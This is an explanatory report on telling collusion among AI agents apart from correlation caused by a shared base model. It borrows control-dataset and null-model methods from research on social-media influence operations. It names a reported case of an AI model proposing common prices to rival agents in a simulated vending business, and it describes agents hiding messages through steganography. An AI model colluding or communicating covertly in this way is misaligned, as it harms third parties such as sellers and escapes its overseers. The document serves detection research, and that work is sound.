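# Telling collusion from shared-model correlation: control datasets for detecting coordination among AI agents

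## When do similar actions by AI agents count as collusion?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, calling software tools, sending messages and making choices such as what to buy or how much to bid. Agents with different owners increasingly interact in the same markets and on the same platforms. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists three ways such groups fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Investigators usually detect collusion by looking for similar behavior, such as accounts that post at the same times or bidders whose prices move together. Similar behavior is weaker evidence of collusion among AI agents than among people, because many agents run on the same few models, and copies of one model can act alike without any contact.

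Suppose two furniture retailers each use an AI purchasing agent to bid for surplus stock in a weekly sealed-bid auction. Week after week, the two bids are within one percent of each other, and the seller begins to suspect collusion. The seller sees only each agent's behavioural trace, the record of messages, tool calls, choices and their times that an outsider can observe. It does not see the base model, which is the trained language model an agent runs on, or the rest of the deployment, meaning the prompt, tools and settings the operator has given that model.

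Agents may act alike because they face the same facts. Sheng and Guo (2026), in *Beyond Independent Values*, had language-model agents bid on behalf of rival brands for one advertising slot in a chatbot's answer. Each agent received a brand profile, the user's conversation and a signal of current demand that all the brands shared. Two brands' bids for the same query had a correlation of +0.66. The correlation was +0.78 when the prompt had the agents judge the conversation and +0.06 when it told them to calculate.

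The retailers may also have bought the same base model. Two agents running on it will tend to interpret an auction notice the same way and shade their bids by similar amounts. Shared-model correlation is similarity that arises because agents run on the same or similar base models, without any contact between them.

Agents can also act alike because one copies the other. If the seller publishes past bids, an agent can follow its rival's pricing without communicating with it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists observation and imitation among the tacit forms of collusion.

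Finally, agents may act alike because they have arranged to. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported that the model Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, had proposed common price levels to rival agents. The model later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked", according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). Other agents have left messages for one another on boards like the one that *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) analyses. Agents that follow a plan fixed in advance don't need to exchange messages.

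Coordination is dependence between agents' actions that arises because the agents communicate, follow a common plan or respond to one another. It includes both imitation and arrangements. Shared facts and a shared base model also make agents' actions dependent, but that dependence is not coordination.

### Published definitions of collusion

Coordination is often harmless. The retailers' agents might stagger their collections so that lorries do not queue at the seller's warehouse. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) calls the difficulty of separating beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion the boundary problem. Researchers define the boundary differently, and the difference that matters most for detection is how much of a link between the agents each definition requires.

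*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) defines collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. In secret collusion, agents hide their messages inside innocent-looking text, a technique called steganography. Suppose an agent's objective is the sum of two parts, how well it reaches its goal and how well it keeps to side conditions such as obeying the law. If collusion raises the first part and lowers the second only when someone detects it, then secret collusion gives the highest total, and optimisation can lead agents to it even if no one intended to deceive.

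A designer's rules are a workable standard for identifying collusion inside one company's system, but two rival retailers have no common designer. Idowu and colleagues take a definition from economics that fits this case better, in which collusion is a coordinated deviation from prescribed rules or norms to gain an advantage at the expense of others. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) defines collusion by payoffs alone. Formally, one set of strategies is collusive relative to another if every colluder does better under it and every victim does worse. Read literally, this definition can include two copies of one model that independently bid low, since both buyers may gain while the seller loses.

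Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that a payoff definition assumes language models have coherent preferences, which nobody has established. They instead require that the agents communicated, even if only through intermediaries or by watching one another's past actions; that they took a harmful action; and that the communication caused the action, meaning the agents would have behaved differently without it. In practice, they drop the causal condition and require only communication and harm, because investigators often cannot rerun events with the messages removed.

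With that concession, shared-model correlation can again count as collusion. Suppose the retailers' agents exchange a few messages about delivery dates, and each then bids unfairly low because its base model is prone to do so. They have communicated and done harm, but neither acted because of the other. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) uses an even looser standard and counts any secret coordination that emerges from shared incentives, with no direct communication, as tacit collusion.

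Collusion here means coordination that benefits the participants and goes against the wishes or interests of their overseers or of third parties, such as the seller. The harm condition is close to the one economists use. The definition also requires a link between the agents, following Rose and colleagues, but it counts a common plan as a link even if the agents never exchange messages.

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a serious case for a wider definition. It starts from two firms whose bidding agents run on the same model and never communicate, while the seller still receives less than two independent bidders would pay. Xu and colleagues apply the word "conspiracy" to any dependence between the parts of the bids that public information does not explain, whether or not the firms know of it. Their definition is the right one for measuring what the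 seller lost. An accusation of collusion needs more than dependence, because it blames somebody for the link, and because having too many buyers on one model requires a different remedy from a bidding ring. In an auction market on the Ethereum blockchain, Xu and colleagues found five pairs of bidding identities with correlations of up to +0.992, but each pair belonged to a single operator, which is lawful. They conclude that a regulator would do better to count independent decision-makers than to look for conspirators.

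### The common-cause problem

Two events can be correlated because one causes the other or because a third causes both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave this idea its standard form in a 1956 book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of a travelling theatre troupe. The two lead actors eat at the same restaurants, where the food is bad on one night in ten. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17 percent of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.89 percent of nights (0.17 × 0.17), but both are ill on 7.3 percent.

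Neither actor infects the other, and the excess of joint illness disappears within each kind of night. On bad-food nights both are ill with probability 0.64, exactly 0.8 × 0.8, and on other nights the probability is 0.01, exactly 0.1 × 0.1. Events *A* and *B* are positively correlated when *p*(*A* and *B*) > *p*(*A*)*p*(*B*). A common cause *C* "screens off" one from the other when *p*(*A* and *B* | *C*) = *p*(*A* | *C*)*p*(*B* | *C*) and the same equality holds when *C* is absent.

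Two causal diagrams describe the retailers' case. In the innocent one, arrows run from "auction facts" and "base model" to both "first bid" and "second bid", and no arrow joins the bids. The collusive diagram keeps these arrows and adds either an arrow from one agent to the other, representing a message or an imitated bid, or a "plan" with arrows to both bids. Because a plan and a base model are both common causes of the bids, an investigator cannot tell from the bids' similarity which of the two is at work until they have accounted for the base model by some other means.

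Accounting for the facts alone is not enough when agents also share a model, because the correlation that comes from the model remains. Xu and colleagues showed this by deploying 20 language models from 19 developers under three different prompts each and having the resulting 60 agents bid in 200 rounds of a simulated auction. An auditor then subtracted from each bid whatever the visible features of the order could explain, and correlated the remainders. The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was 0.3 for the following results. A crude correction for two of the six features left a correlation of +0.110 between agents on the same model and +0.023 between agents on different models. A thorough correction, which used all six features with their squares and interactions, left +0.053 and +0.0001, respectively.

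Accounting for the shared facts therefore removed almost all the correlation between agents on different models, but only part of the correlation between agents on the same model. The remaining same-model correlation was small, ranging from +0.17 to −0.05 across developers, and its 95 percent interval included zero at temperatures of 0.6 and above. It would not by itself bring two bids within a percent of each other, so most of that similarity must come from agents responding in the same way to the same facts. But a sensitive enough detector would pick up the remaining correlation, even though the agents had no contact.

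A regression on order features has difficulty controlling for the base model, because the model may respond to an order in ways too complex for the auditor's formula to capture. A more direct method is an isolated-copy control, in which the auditor runs copies of the same base model on the same tasks and settings, with no means of contact between them. Each copy samples its text independently, so the copies' bids are independent given the model, the prompts and the auction. If the agents under investigation bid more alike than the control copies do, that suggests contact, a plan, or a shared input the auditor has missed.

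### Testing likeness against a null model

Suppose we label each retailer's weekly bid "high" or "low", and the two agents' labels match in nine of ten auctions. Whether that is a lot depends on the null model, a statistical description of how similar the traces would be without coordination.

The simplest null model has each agent choosing high or low independently, like a coin toss, so that they match half the time. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of matches and mismatches, ten contain exactly nine matches and one contains ten. The p-value is the probability, under the null model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed; here it is 11/1,024, or about 1 percent. Many auditors would stop there and accuse. Now suppose that isolated copies of the retailers' base model, on auctions like these, match eight times in ten. Under that null model the chance of nine or more matches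 is about 38 percent, and the same record is unremarkable. (In neither case is the p-value the probability that the agents are innocent, which also depends on how common collusion is.)

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a detector flags. A rule that flags nine or more matches will flag about 11 of every 1,000 innocent pairs that behave like coins, and about 376 of every 1,000 that behave like these copies. An auditor who forgets to include copies of one model will therefore report a rate of about 1 percent when the rate for such pairs is about 38 percent. As Rose and colleagues formally state, "no collusion" covers a family of possible descriptions, and a test has a false-positive rate of at most α only if that limit holds for every one of them.

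Researchers often report a detector's quality as its AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three colluding pairs have 10, 9 and 7 matches, and four innocent pairs whose agents run on different models have 8, 6, 5 and 4. The guilty pair scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible comparisons, for an AUROC of 0.92. If the innocent pairs are replaced with four whose agents share a model, with 9, 8, 8 and 7 matches, the AUROC falls to 0.67, counting ties as half. The detector and the colluding pairs are the same in both calculations, so how informative an AUROC is depends on the innocent cases used to compute it.

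A detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable, because an investigator has to set a threshold and large systems contain many pairs of agents. Two hundred agents form 19,900 pairs. If every pair is innocent, a false-positive rate of 1 percent produces about 199 false accusations, and a rate of 0.1 percent produces about 20. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) evaluates one of its monitors at these two rates.

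The method of checking suspicious similarity against innocent behaviour comes from research on information operations, which are coordinated, deceptive campaigns to manipulate public debate, often run by a state through false accounts. Researchers compare suspected accounts with a control dataset, which contains records from accounts they believe were not coordinating, collected under comparable conditions. The analogy with AI agents is weakest for shared-model correlation, where agents act alike because they run on the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. The people behind ordinary accounts do not share a set of weights.

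## How do researchers build control data for influence operations on social media?

In October 2018 Twitter, now called X, began publishing the posts of accounts it had removed for taking part in state-backed information operations. By X's count, it had released 37 such datasets from 17 countries by early 2022, with more than 200 million posts. The datasets record in detail what the campaign accounts did, but not whether ordinary accounts were doing the same things.

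Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, studied accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency aimed at American readers. They linked two accounts if both posted the same message within one minute, or if they reposted the same messages within a minute of each other at least ten times. This rule caught more than 80 percent of the campaign's accounts and flagged about 1 percent of comparable American users. The first figure is evidence that the rule works only because the second is so low, since a rule that flagged everybody would catch all of the campaign's accounts.

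Those users are the negative class, the examples that a detector should not flag. Guo and Vosoughi (2022), in *A Large-Scale Longitudinal Multimodal Dataset of State-Backed Information Operations on Twitter*, point out that researchers with only the removed accounts can compare one state's campaign with another's but cannot train a detector to identify campaign posts among ordinary ones. Researchers also need a negative class to measure the false-positive rate and the precision, which is the share of flagged accounts that really belong to a campaign. Many studies still lack one. According to the survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), labelled data is so scarce that researchers often just check whether the accounts a method has flagged look coordinated. Innocent accounts that happen to act alike would also pass that check.

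### Matching accounts by hashtag and date

In *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2025) built control data for 26 campaigns that the platform had attributed to 16 state actors. The campaigns involved about 15,400 accounts. The control data contains over 13 million posts from about 303,000 accounts.

The team looked for people who discussed the same topics at the same time as the campaign but did not belong to it, and used hashtags to identify topics. For each campaign, they listed every hashtag its accounts had used. They then queried the platform's API, the interface through which outside programs can request data, for other accounts that had used the same hashtag on the same date. If a campaign account posted with #election on September 10, 2019, other accounts that used #election that day could become controls. The team then downloaded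 up to 100 of each control account's posts from that day, on any subject. Most earlier collections had kept only the control accounts' posts on the campaign's topics, while Twitter had released the campaign accounts' complete histories. With those collections, a classifier could have told the two groups apart by how varied their posts were, a difference created by the collection method.

For a similar reason, Seckin and colleagues deleted any data field that existed for only one of the two groups. They also replaced account names and links with codes. Each account has the same code throughout, so researchers can still see when a campaign account and an ordinary account mention the same person.

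The controls only partly cover what the campaigns did. In the median campaign, control accounts engaged with 17 percent of the accounts that campaign members had mentioned, replied to or reposted. They used 31 percent of the campaign's hashtags and posted on 44 percent of the days it was active. Coverage varies widely between campaigns. Controls for one Iranian campaign used 3 percent of its hashtags, while those for one Venezuelan campaign used 73 percent.

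These gaps limit what a comparison can show. If two campaign accounts keep reposting the same small news site, researchers need to know how often ordinary users repost it to judge whether that is odd. But the controls contain no engagement with 83 percent of the accounts that the median campaign engaged with. They also contain no posts on more than half of that campaign's active days, so if a news event made everybody post at once on one of those days, the data would include only the campaign's burst.

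The campaign may have invented some of the missing hashtags, leaving nothing to collect if nobody else used them. Others may have had ordinary users who deleted their accounts before the team looked. The dataset can't distinguish these cases. Nobody can rerun the events of September 2019 to find out, although auditors of AI agents can sometimes rerun the events they study.

### Easier and harder control groups

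The simplest control is a random sample of users. Schoch and colleagues argue that this makes detection trivial, because people in different time zones who speak different languages rarely post the same message in the same minute, and many of them barely post. A detector tested this way may have learned only to separate busy accounts from quiet ones.

Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Content-based features predict social media influence operations*, narrowed the pool to American users and added a second sample of politically interested American users, identified by the politicians they followed. This is a fairer comparison for campaigns in English. But someone can follow several politicians and never join the debate that a campaign tries to enter. Schoch and colleagues add that a sample of politicians' followers may include bots created to inflate follower counts.

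Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, instead looked for legitimate groups that coordinate. They collected 527 accounts from the US Congress, 568 from the UK Parliament and 818 from academic and professional security researchers, plus 543 found by a random walk through lists of whom people follow. Legislators repeat a party message and academics promote the same conference, so they are a harder test than random users. But staff often run politicians' accounts, while the campaigns imitated ordinary citizens of places such as Serbia and Honduras, so a detector's error rate on members of Congress is a poor guide to its error rate on ordinary Hondurans.

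Choosing control accounts that post about the same subjects as a campaign brings the controls closer to the people at risk of false accusation. For each of four campaigns, Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024), in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, searched for posts from the campaign's active period that contained keywords associated with it. Guo and Vosoughi used a random 1 percent sample of all tweets, which the Internet Archive had saved. For each month, they kept the posts that contained any of the campaign's 15 most important hashtags. That gave them 667,803 ordinary accounts across 28 sub-datasets, but only about 1.35 million posts, or about two per account.

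Two posts per account may be enough to study how propaganda is worded, but they are far too few to study coordination, which is a relation between accounts. If two ordinary users post the same link, and each post has a 1 percent chance of entering the sample, both will be in the sample only once in 10,000 times. Guo and Vosoughi also removed every control post whose text or image matched a campaign post. That makes sense for a content classifier, but it removes the posts of people who shared a campaign's message in good faith, and a coordination detector is especially likely to wrongly flag those people.

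Schoch and colleagues built two control samples for each of the campaigns they studied closely, one of users in the targeted country and one of users there who had also used the campaign's hashtags during a few days when the campaign was pushing them. In both, they matched campaign accounts to ordinary accounts that posted about as often. They also tested a genuine grassroots effort, the German vaccination campaign #allesindenArm, and found about as much message coordination as among the random users. This is reassuring, but it is a single case, and a disciplined party or a fan club might give quite different results.

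Controls can also match campaign accounts too closely. Because Seckin and colleagues selected controls that used the campaign's hashtags on the same day, the controls share hashtags with one another more than ordinary users do. Hashtag sharing among campaign accounts then stands out less, even if a plan produced it. Detection on these data is difficult. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) scored accounts by how many kinds of behaviour linked them to another account more strongly than in shuffled data. The median AUROC across the 26 campaigns was 0.56, barely above chance, and it rose to 0.64 when they included the app each account posted from. Their method differs from that of Schoch and colleagues, so the weaker result can't be attributed to the choice of controls alone.

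### Two verdicts that changed with the control

Vargas and colleagues show how a detector can perform on an unfamiliar but innocent community. For each group of accounts, they built networks connecting accounts that had posted the same link, hashtag or text within a minute of each other, and a network of reposts. They summarised each network in seven numbers, including the size of its largest connected cluster, and trained a classifier on the previous 60 days.

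When the campaigns and communities in the test also appeared in the training data, the classifier's precision was 0.985 and its recall, the share of campaign activity it detected, was 0.982. When neither the campaign nor the community appeared in the training data, recall fell only to 0.877, but precision fell to 0.602. In a version of the test with rarer campaigns, precision was 0.283, so about seven in ten alarms were false.

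False alarms surged in February 2019, when members of Congress all reacted to the State of the Union address. The classifier also misclassified Congress as a campaign when the president declared a national emergency that month, and it made the same error with the UK Parliament on Remembrance Sunday. Events like these explain only three of the ten days with the most errors; on the other seven, the communities were fairly quiet. Because the harder test changed both the campaigns and the communities, it doesn't isolate the effect of the controls. Still, the extra errors were mainly false positives, and testing only on familiar communities would have made the detector look nearly perfect.

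The second case reversed a published finding. In *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) examined 84,262 accounts from Twitter's archive and found that campaigns from different countries reposted, mentioned and replied to one another. They concluded that thirteen states were deliberately working together. But they had assumed that every interaction between two state-backed accounts was coordinated, and they had no matched group of ordinary users to show how much contact to expect by chance.

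Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, supplied one by using the control data of Seckin and colleagues. For an account *i* and a foreign campaign *c*, they defined a suspiciousness score:

Score(*i*, *c*) = (*S*(*i*, *c*) / *S*(*i*)) × (*S*(*i*, *c*) / *P*(*c*))

Here *S*(*i*, *c*) is the number of times account *i* reposted accounts in campaign *c*, *S*(*i*) is the total number of reposts by *i*, and *P*(*c*) is the number of original posts by *c*. Replies get a separate score of the same form. An account that makes 20 reposts, 10 of them from a campaign with 100 posts, scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. An account that makes 1,000 reposts, 10 of them from a campaign with 10,000 posts, scores 0.00001. The measure therefore allows for busy accounts reposting large campaigns by chance.

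They calculated the same score for the ordinary users associated with each pair of states, and tested whether the campaign accounts' scores tended to be higher. They made similar comparisons for shared hashtags, links, reposts and wording, running 197 tests in all. No pair of states showed a significant excess. The Qatari campaign and the joint Egyptian and Emirati one had looked connected in the raw totals, but ordinary users associated with the two sides had about as much contact with each other when discussing the same subjects (p = 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies).

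This undermines Wang and colleagues' inference, but it doesn't prove that no states cooperated. Control data existed for only seven of their thirteen state campaigns, leaving out Saudi Arabia, Serbia and Turkey, among others. The test also detects a general upward shift in scores, so it could miss a few cooperating accounts among thousands. By Wang and colleagues' count, only 143 of 1,741 Russian accounts had any contact with another state's campaign.

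### Errors in the labels

All these comparisons assume that the controls are innocent, but Seckin and colleagues concede that some probably aren't. If a campaign account once used #crypto, the controls may include a ring of spammers promoting a cryptocurrency, and a detector that correctly flags them will be scored as producing false positives. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 control accounts are in such a ring, and a detector flags all 20 along with 10 innocent users. Its measured false-positive rate is 3 percent, while the true rate is about 1 percent. If researchers use the same controls to set a baseline, the spammers make ordinary behaviour look more coordinated than it is, and the detector may miss a real campaign.

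Guo and Vosoughi found that Twitter had suspended 92,649 of their 667,803 "normal" accounts, or 14 percent, presumably for reasons other than state propaganda. Not all of those accounts were coordinating, but the share is too large to ignore when a detector's target error rate is 1 percent. The controls may also include campaign accounts that the platform missed. Those accounts would have used the campaign's hashtags on the campaign's dates, so researchers searching for controls are likely to find them and label them innocent.

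Another bias arises when a dataset covers more of some accounts' histories than others. The 503 accounts in the Cuban campaign have about 9,500 posts each, spanning over a decade, while their 30,099 controls have about 45 each. A single control account's posts typically cover only a short period, so two controls from different days have no chance to post together, and the controls will look more independent than they were. A classifier might also seem to detect propaganda when it has only learned to recognise a long history. A similar problem has occurred in bot detection. Hays and Schutzman (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found that very simple decision rules nearly matched the best tools on most available datasets, because the rules picked up on how researchers had collected and labelled the accounts. Performance didn't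 carry over to new datasets. Seckin and colleagues suggest selecting campaign and control accounts that were active at the same times, which reduces the problem but requires discarding data.

When researchers choose controls by shared hashtags, a campaign account that never uses one may have no proper counterpart, while a very popular hashtag brings in many unusually active users with little connection to the campaign. The ratio of controls to campaign accounts also varies widely. One Russian campaign has 24 accounts and 36,533 controls. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a detector would flag about 365 of those controls, so even if it caught all 24 campaign accounts, about 94 percent of the accounts it flagged would be controls. The joint Egyptian and Emirati campaign has 240 accounts and only 370 controls. If the same detector caught all 240, it would flag about 4 controls, and less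 than 2 percent of the accounts it flagged would be controls.

The positive labels are also uncertain, because they come from the platform. Twitter didn't publish its methods, and Schoch and colleagues worry that it may have found campaigns by looking for the same synchronised posting that they were testing. In that case a detector could score well just by reproducing Twitter's choices. There is some evidence against this. Renée DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, recalls that platforms could see IP addresses, login patterns and device information that outside researchers could not. Schoch and colleagues also found that Twitter had released accounts from one Iranian operation in batches months apart, although accounts in different batches had posted identical messages, which suggests that Twitter wasn't relying on identical posts at the time. Their best safeguard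 was a South Korean campaign whose account names investigators had taken from the laptops of secret service agents, a rare case where the labels didn't depend on any detector.

Even a correct label applies to the account, not to each of its posts. Some campaigns took over existing accounts, and the campaign data still includes those accounts' earlier, innocent posts. Labels may also be wrong. X invites people to appeal if it has listed their accounts by mistake, and it hid the names of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers partly to protect any authentic users it had included.

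### Access to platform data in 2026

Researchers could not easily build this collection today. In 2022, Twitter stopped public releases and began sharing new datasets only with approved members of a research consortium. Later that year, it put the total at 52 datasets. After the company became X, its website still offered the older public archive for download, but Pote and colleagues reported in October 2026 that the data was no longer available from the company. The controls would be even harder to replace because collecting them depended on cheap access to Twitter's API. X has since made that access very expensive. It has also removed the field naming the app behind each post, which had raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.64.

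Academics can still request the finished dataset through the Observatory on Social Media's online record, *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024), but each researcher may download only one file a day. At that rate, a researcher working alone would need almost two years to obtain all 703 files. The observatory does not answer requests from institutions in seven countries, including China, Cuba, Iran, Russia and Venezuela, whose campaigns account for much of the data.

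Other platforms haven't filled the gap. Most offer researchers little or no API access, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers access to public data, which could in principle supply new controls. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) tested two of the resulting services, the TikTok Research API and the Meta Content Library. The researchers recorded every post shown in two test accounts' feeds during two election periods, then requested the same posts through the services. Both services systematically lost data by excluding some content, removing details from posts and restricting how researchers could use the service. These losses are serious for control data because a missing post by an ordinary user makes ordinary users look less alike.

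New detectors therefore still depend on old campaigns. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, published in November 2026, uses 20 campaigns from Twitter's archive, the most recent released in February 2021.

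## How is similarity between two accounts tested against chance?

To use control accounts, an investigator needs to measure how similar two accounts are and estimate how similar they would be if they were unconnected. Most researchers measure similarity in much the same way but estimate the chance level differently, and which accounts they accuse depends on that estimate.

### From shared items to a network of accounts

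*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general framework. The investigator starts with a guess about how a campaign behaves, for instance that its accounts push the same links. They build a table with a row for each account and a column for each item, such as a link, a hashtag or a reposted message, and enter how often each account used each item. They compute the similarity between every pair of rows, connect the most similar accounts in a network and look for clusters. The framework assumes that authentic users act more or less independently, so a surprising lack of independence counts as evidence of coordination.

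Here is a small, invented piece of such a table, from a dataset of 1,000 accounts:

| | #election (500 users) | #football (100 users) | #oldbridge (4 users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Account B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Account C | 0 | 4 | 1 |

A and B both post mostly about the election, but half the accounts in the dataset post about it too. A and C have only #oldbridge in common, which almost nobody uses. Because a shared rare item is more informative than a shared popular one, researchers often use TF-IDF weights (short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency"). In the version that Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) use in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, the weight of item *j* is

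idf(*j*) = ln(1 + *N* / *n*(*j*))

where *N* is the number of accounts and *n*(*j*) is the number that used the item. The weights here are 1.10 for #election, 2.40 for #football and 5.53 for #oldbridge. Multiplying each count by its item's weight gives a list of numbers for each account, *x*(*a*, *j*). The similarity of accounts *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

*s*(*a*, *b*) = Σ *x*(*a*, *j*) *x*(*b*, *j*) / (√Σ *x*(*a*, *j*)² × √Σ *x*(*b*, *j*)²)

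The cosine is 0 if two accounts share no items and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions. With raw counts, the similarity is 0.94 between A and B and 0.06 between A and C. With the weights, the similarities are 0.55 and 0.39.

We can't tell from the weights whether 0.39 is high. For many years, researchers mostly dealt with this by setting a strict cut-off. In a study of Twitter posts about the White Helmets, a volunteer group in the Syrian civil war, Pacheco and colleagues kept the 0.5 percent of links with the highest similarity. This cut-off keeps links even when the dataset contains no campaign, so they recommended checking the resulting clusters by hand.

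*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) tested such cut-offs on labelled campaigns from six countries. Keeping the top 0.5 percent of links between accounts gave an average AUROC of 0.55 for shared reposts and 0.61 for shared web links, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Looser cut-offs, tuned on the labels, raised these to 0.69 and 0.72, but investigators have no labels for a new campaign.

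### Eight posts in common

A null model replaces the arbitrary cut-off with a probability. Suppose two accounts each share 100 of the 10,000 posts in circulation. If both picked at random, each of the first account's posts would have a 1 percent chance of being among the second's, so the accounts would have one post in common on average. Suppose they actually have eight in common.

Tumminello, Miccichè and colleagues (2010), in *Statistically validated networks in bipartite complex systems*, calculate the probability of such an overlap with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing from an urn without putting anything back. If the accounts share *d*₁ and *d*₂ of *N* posts, the probability of exactly *X* in common is

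P(*X*) = C(*d*₁, *X*) × C(*N* − *d*₁, *d*₂ − *X*) / C(*N*, *d*₂)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Adding up the probabilities for eight or more gives about 1 in 150,000. (The Poisson approximation, which is easier to do by hand, gives about 1 in 100,000.)

A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, and about three pairs would have eight or more posts in common by luck. Eight posts in common therefore looks like strong evidence only for a pair that somebody already suspected. To account for the number of pairs, Tumminello and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. At a level of 1 percent, each pair here would need a p-value below 0.00000002, which takes at least eleven posts in common.

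Very active accounts need a different baseline. Two accounts that each share 1,000 of the 10,000 posts should have about 100 in common by chance, so a rule that flags pairs with eight or more posts in common would flag almost every such pair. The hypergeometric formula accounts for this because each account's activity is one of its inputs. Cosine similarity divides by the length of each account's vector, but this only partly corrects for activity. Without weights, the cosine expected by chance is about 0.01 for two accounts that each share 100 posts and 0.1 for two that each share 1,000.

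Popular items are a worse problem, because the formula treats every post as equally likely to be shared. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 posts go viral, and 20 of each account's 100 shares are of those posts. By chance, two accounts would then have an average of four viral posts (20 × 20 / 100) and 0.65 others (80 × 80 / 9,900) in common. The probability of eight or more in common rises from 1 in 150,000 to about 6 percent. Among a thousand such accounts, roughly 30,000 pairs would have at least eight posts in common without any contact.

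Catalano and Mantegna (2026), in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, derive a general correction. If *k* is the number of accounts that shared a post, *d* the number of posts an account shared, and *L* the total number of shares, then the probability that this account shared this post is roughly *kd*/*L*. Multiplying the probabilities for two accounts and adding up over all posts gives

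expected overlap ≈ (*d*₁*d*₂ / *N*) × (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the variance of the posts' popularity divided by the square of its mean. If all posts are equally popular, ρ is zero and the simple answer is right. In the viral example ρ is about 3.65, which gives the 4.65 posts calculated above. The approximation works only for sparse data, where *kd*/*L* stays below 1.

Catalano and Mantegna also measured how much the choice of null model matters. In a network of 66 organisms linked by the gene families they share, 2,067 of the 2,145 pairs passed the simple hypergeometric test. Only 882 passed a test based on randomly rewiring the network while keeping each organism's number of families and each family's number of organisms exactly fixed. The simple test can also pass too few pairs. In a network of ingredients that appear in the same recipes, where ρ was only 0.02, it passed 293 pairs and the rewiring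 test passed 373.

As one remedy, Tumminello and colleagues grouped the gene families by how many organisms had them and ran the test separately within each group, so that every family in a test was equally common. This needs a lot of data. When they studied films that share actors, the groups had too little data, so they used the simple formula and warned that it would produce some false links.

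### The shuffling null

Silva and colleagues' null model, published in October 2026, controls for both account activity and item popularity. It is a form of permutation test, which shuffles data many times to see how often chance gives a result as extreme as the one observed. Silva and colleagues list each use of an item on its own line, with the account in one column and the item in the other, then shuffle only the item column. Each account keeps its level of activity and each item keeps its popularity, but which accounts used which items is now random.

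If accounts A, B and C from the table above were the whole dataset, the list would have fifteen lines, two of them for #oldbridge. A shuffle gives one of those lines to A and the other to C about 24 percent of the time. With so few posts, their shared use of this rare hashtag is weak evidence.

For this reason, Silva and colleagues score an account only if it has at least ten posts of the relevant kind and has used at least ten different items. They also drop any item used by fewer than ten accounts. This removes noise, but it would also remove a hashtag used only by a ring of nine accounts promoting it.

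They run the test separately for reposts, hashtags and web links. For each pair of accounts, they generate *B* = 100,000 chance similarities and count how many are at least as high as the observed one. If that count is β, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + β) / (1 + *B*)

Adding one avoids a p-value of zero, and the smallest possible value is about 0.00001. Repeating the full shuffle for every pair would take too long, so Silva and colleagues draw items at random from the pooled list for representative accounts at each level of activity. This keeps each item's popularity right on average but not in every draw. Catalano and Mantegna's results suggest that such shortcuts can affect which links are detected. They tested a null model that preserved the totals on both sides only on average. It produced no false links but missed between 32 and 57 percent of the links that exact rewiring supported, because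 letting the totals vary widened the range of overlaps expected by chance. *Beyond Direct Retweets* (2026) uses the same averaged model to decide which verified Twitter accounts have unusually similar audiences. Silva and colleagues' shortcut differs in keeping each account's activity fixed, and they leave its effect for future work.

In their hashtag data from a Cuban campaign, the similarity expected by chance rises with activity. The median similarity under the null model is about 0.2 for two accounts with ten hashtag uses each, and above 0.9 for two accounts with 500 uses each. Very active accounts that draw on the same pool of hashtags end up with similar lists because a large sample has nearly the same mix of hashtags as the pool.

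As a result, the same similarity can be unusual for one pair of accounts and unremarkable for another. Silva and colleagues pick out two pairs of campaign accounts that both have a similarity of about 0.74, so any fixed cut-off would treat them the same. For the less active pair, the p-value is below 0.01, so chance rarely produces so close a match. For the more active pair, it is above 0.9, so most pairs that active would be more alike by chance.

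### Combining the evidence

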